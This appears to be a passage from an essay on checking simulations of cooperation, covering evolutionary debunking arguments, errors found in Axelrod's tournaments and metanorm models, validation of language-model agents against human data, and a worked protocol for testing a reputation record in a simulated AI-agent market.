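People who want a value to matter in the long run have reason to care whether it can survive competition, because a value cannot guide anyone once nobody holds it. If kind agents die out in a simulation, the designer learns that they may need protection, such as the freedom to choose their partners. Whether they survive is not evidence of whether kindness is good. Making the games short enough lets Always Defect win, for example, without making defection any better.

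Philosophers have debated a similar question about human values. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have had the same effect if the belief were false.

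According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped human values by favouring whatever helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not it was morally right. On this view, people's confidence in those values is unjustified. These arguments are very controversial, and Dale and Saad do not assume that they succeed. Some critics object that the same reasoning would discredit too many other beliefs.

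Dale and Saad's reasoning about human values is easier to apply to a tournament, because the designer of a simulation wrote the rules that determine success, while people have to reconstruct what natural selection rewarded in their ancestors. If agents multiply according to their points, and points do not measure moral worth, then a value's success is no reason to think it good.

If the points measure something like the welfare of all the players, success counts for something, but only because the designer had already decided that welfare was good. That judgement may itself be a product of selection. Joyce argues that human moral values come from an innate capacity that evolved to foster cooperation. If so, people's approval of a simulation in which cooperators win is not independent confirmation, because selection for cooperation may have produced both the result and the approval.

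Some philosophers think that moral facts depend on the attitudes of the people who make moral judgements, so a different evolutionary history would have led to different moral facts. This view doesn't make survival in a simulation any more relevant to morality, because the attitudes that count are those of actual moral thinkers, and a simulated strategy such as Tit for Tat has none.

Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments. A mistaken change could be catastrophic, while people could correct a missed one later. The same caution seems right for a designer whose preferred values have lost a tournament.

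### Agents that learn the tournament

When designers train an agent only to score highly in a known tournament, it learns what works in that particular tournament. Axelrod's evolving strategies, for example, learned to exploit one of their eight fixed opponents.

Knight and colleagues' large tournament is a mild test of how well such training carries over to new opponents. Two trained strategies, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 and Evolved HMM 5, came first and second among the strategies in the software library. They kept those places when the programs from 1980 were added, so their training was useful outside the library too. But the human-designed Omega TFT rose from twelfth to third, while the trained PSO Gambler 1_1_1 fell from eighth to thirteenth. More than three-quarters of the enlarged field still came from the library, and a field made up entirely of unfamiliar strategies might have changed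 the ranking much more.

Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models may reproduce events from the texts they were trained on. Even without special training for a tournament, a model may cooperate because the game resembles Axelrod's, which its training texts described. Testers should therefore also try unfamiliar stories and payoffs.

### Comparing with theory

Researchers can catch some mistakes by working out in advance what a simulation should do. In a review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore discusses an error that the economist John Nachbar found in Axelrod's evolutionary runs. Axelrod had inadvertently used a game with a fixed end.

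The games in Axelrod's second tournament lasted 63, 77, 151 or 308 moves, or a fifth length that Knight and colleagues infer was 156. No game went past move 308, so a player could defect on that move without retaliation, and cooperation could unravel from there back to the first move. If every possible strategy had entered, the winners would never have cooperated. Hoffmann reports that when Nachbar simulated games of two and six rounds, with players that could remember the whole game, the populations ended in mutual defection.

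The error had little effect on Axelrod's own results, because none of the 63 programs exploited the ending. Bruce Linster, another economist, repeated the runs with an infinitely repeated game and got similar results. A mixture of strategies survived, and Tit for Tat was the most common but made up only a little over a sixth of the population. Tit for Tat had ended up the most common in five of the six starting mixtures Axelrod tried, but when Linster explored starting mixtures systematically, it ended up the most common in only about a quarter of cases.

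Longer runs cast doubt on another of Axelrod's conclusions. He expected strategies that open by defecting to decline once they ran out of players to exploit. Binmore cites much longer simulations by Probst in which reciprocators like Tit for Tat did well at first, but strategies that opened by defecting won in the end.

A designer can also use theory to check a finished run quickly. Under proportional growth, a population that starts with every entrant present can settle only at an equilibrium. If any of the original entrants would earn more against the final population than the survivors do, the program contains an error or the run stopped too soon. Binmore complains that he has never known anyone who runs simulations to rethink a result after learning that it was not an equilibrium.

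### Writing the program again

Writing a second version of a program can reveal errors that rerunning the first will not. In Danny Champion's entry, for example, a count carried over from one match to the next, which could make a hostile opponent look friendly and stop the program from retaliating.

Knight and colleagues fixed this with a single line of code. They also tried a separate version written from Axelrod's description, and Champion's program still moved further than any other leading entry. Their correction is therefore unlikely to have caused its fall from second place.

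Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, found a more serious problem when they rewrote Axelrod's 1986 simulation of social norms. Twenty agents have chances to break a rule, which earns the offender 3 points and takes 1 from everyone else. An agent that sees the offence can give up 2 points to make the offender lose 9. An agent's boldness determines how much risk of being seen it accepts, and its vengefulness is its chance of punishing an offence it sees. Because punishing loses an agent points, vengefulness tends to decline, and agents then break the rule freely.

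Axelrod added a metanorm, which let agents also punish those who had failed to punish an offence. He ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the rule held every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The rule almost always held at generation 100 but usually collapsed in the long run.

The rule's success caused the collapse. Very cautious agents break the rule only when hardly anyone is likely to see them. Agents that don't punish these offences are also unlikely to be caught, so vengefulness can decline until breaking the rule is advantageous again.

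Galan and Izquierdo then changed one feature of the metanorm model at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1 to 0.1 per cent | The rule collapsed much sooner |
| Cost and severity of punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | The rule collapsed quickly |
| Reward for breaking the rule raised from 3 to 10 | The rule held in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | The rule almost always collapsed |

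The rule became more secure when agents were more tempted to break it, because frequent offences gave them more chances to catch those who failed to punish. The original penalties were also extreme. In one round, an agent could gain 3 points by breaking the rule but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.

Mutation can turn any population into any other, so the starting point cannot matter in the long run. This simple theoretical argument would have raised doubts about Axelrod's conclusion that the metanorm works if the initial conditions are favourable enough. *Axelrod's metanorms models* notes that the starting point could matter without mutation, because a strategy that took over the whole population would then remain permanently.

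Galan and Izquierdo do not blame Axelrod, who lacked the computing power for such long runs. A million generations may also be irrelevant to a society whose circumstances change much sooner. The metanorm still seems better than the norm alone, which collapsed almost every time. But a designer who relied on the original five runs would have thought the metanorm was safe.

### Comparing with data

A program can work as intended and still be a poor model of the world. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate people. Fifteen used only subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and most drew conclusions from a single run. Some researchers even asked a language model to judge how realistic the agents were.

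Larooij and Törnberg argue that a check must also suit the simulation's purpose. Researchers who want to know how an algorithm affects behaviour on social media need to check when and how users react to each other. They learn little by confirming that simulated posts read like real ones.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared their agents with people who had played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. They did most of the comparison with Llama 4, which they chose because its average cooperation came closest to the human average, so some agreement was to be expected. Cooperation among its agents, as among the people, fell over the early rounds and then levelled off. The table shows the average rate of cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

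| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 36.8% (17.0 points) | 29.1% (6.9 points) |
| Uneven network | 40.5% (15.8 points) | 31.4% (14.8 points) |

On the grid, the agents were much more alike than the people were. They also responded differently from the people to what their neighbours had just done. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random brought their behaviour closer to the people's in some ways but did not correct this.

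The agents' narrower variation would matter a great deal in a study of selection, because selection acts on differences between individuals. If a given increase in cooperation changed fitness by the same amount in both groups, the covariance in the Price equation would be about six times as large for the people as for the agents (17.0² ÷ 6.9²). A simulation could therefore match the current average and still predict the next generation's badly.

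Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, started with individual agents instead. They told a small model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post. They asked 200 times for each post and combination of numbers. They used the answers to predict how far four posts would spread among 1,000 agents, and the predictions closely matched full simulations, including the point at which a post suddenly began to spread widely.

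The predictions were accurate only when the measurements allowed for how many accounts an agent followed. If 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. If 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Using an average response for all agents gave the wrong tipping points.

These two studies suggest checking individuals before groups. A realistic group average does not show that the individuals are realistic, but measurements of individuals in the right context can predict what the group will do. However, Baumann and Starnini's agents had no memory, and the comparison was with other simulated agents rather than real users. Agents that negotiate with each other for months would be much harder to measure.

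### A worked protocol

Suppose a company runs a market where AI agents trade for customers, and wants to know whether a public record of broken agreements would encourage honest dealing. This is a comparison of institutions, so the researchers will simulate the market with and without the record.

Before running any simulations, the researchers publish a falsifiable prediction that the record will raise the proportion of honest runs by at least 10 percentage points. The prediction applies only if each pair of agents trades at least five times on average and no more than 5 per cent of entries in the record are wrong. A run counts as honest if the agents keep at least 80 per cent of their agreements over the last 100 generations. Fitness is an agent's own profit, so the simulation does not reward honesty directly.

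The entrants are 3,600 strategies written by three language models from different companies. Each model writes 300 strategies for each of four dispositions: honest, reciprocal, opportunistic and profit-seeking. A third of the prompts are written as prose, a third as bullet lists and a third as tables. Two other models each translate every strategy into code, so the researchers can see whether the choice of translator affects the result. Each run uses a new selection of strategies, because reusing the same few would show only how much luck affects those few.

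**Held-out entrants.** Clone-proof ratings, which correct for duplicate entrants, cannot account for strategies that nobody entered. A separate team therefore uses a different model to write 300 more strategies. This team knows the rules but has not seen any results, and it tries to defeat the record. Its agents might keep many small agreements and then break a large one, or cheat and return under a new name. The main researchers do not see these strategies until they have finalized the program and the analysis.

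**Parameter sweep.** The researchers try every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Average trades per pair | 2, 5, 10, 50 |
| Wrong entries in the record | 0, 1, 5, 20 per cent |
| Opportunistic and profit-seeking agents at the start | 10, 50, 90 per cent |
| Update rule | Moran process, pairwise imitation |

Ninety-six combinations include the record. Another 24 do not, so its error rate does not apply to them. The claim covers 54 of the 96, and the other 42 help the researchers find out where the record stops working.

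**Number of runs.** Each combination gets 400 runs, or 48,000 in all. With 400 runs on each side of a single comparison, the researchers have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. With 30 on each side, they might need a difference of about 36 points for the same chance. So many runs are affordable because the strategies are already written as code, and having language models choose every move would cost far more.

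The researchers first test the program on cases with known answers. In ten-round games, 10 Tit for Tat players among 90 constant defectors should take over in about 55 per cent of Moran runs. If three dispositions start in equal numbers and use identical strategies, each should win about a third of the time. A second programmer then rebuilds the simulation from its written description, and the two versions must agree before the main runs begin.

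To check the agents, the researchers choose 50 situations from the simulated market and ask each of the three models 200 times what it would do in each. They compare the answers with what the coded strategies do. If the two differ widely, the results apply to the code but not to live agents. Before advising a real market, they would also compare the simulation with trading records, including how much individual traders differ.

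The claim fails if the average gain across the 54 combinations is below 10 points, either with the original entrants or after the held-out strategies join. It also fails if the record makes dealing less honest in any combination and does so again with new random seeds. The repeat is necessary because, even if the record had no effect, chance would produce one or two apparently significant reversals in 54 comparisons.

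Ye and colleagues distinguish settings that represent real differences in the world from details of how the researchers built the simulation. If the record helps only when pairs trade at least ten times, the original claim has failed, but the researchers can test a narrower one with new runs. If it helps only when the prompts are tables, they have no finding about markets, because a prompt's layout corresponds to nothing in a market.
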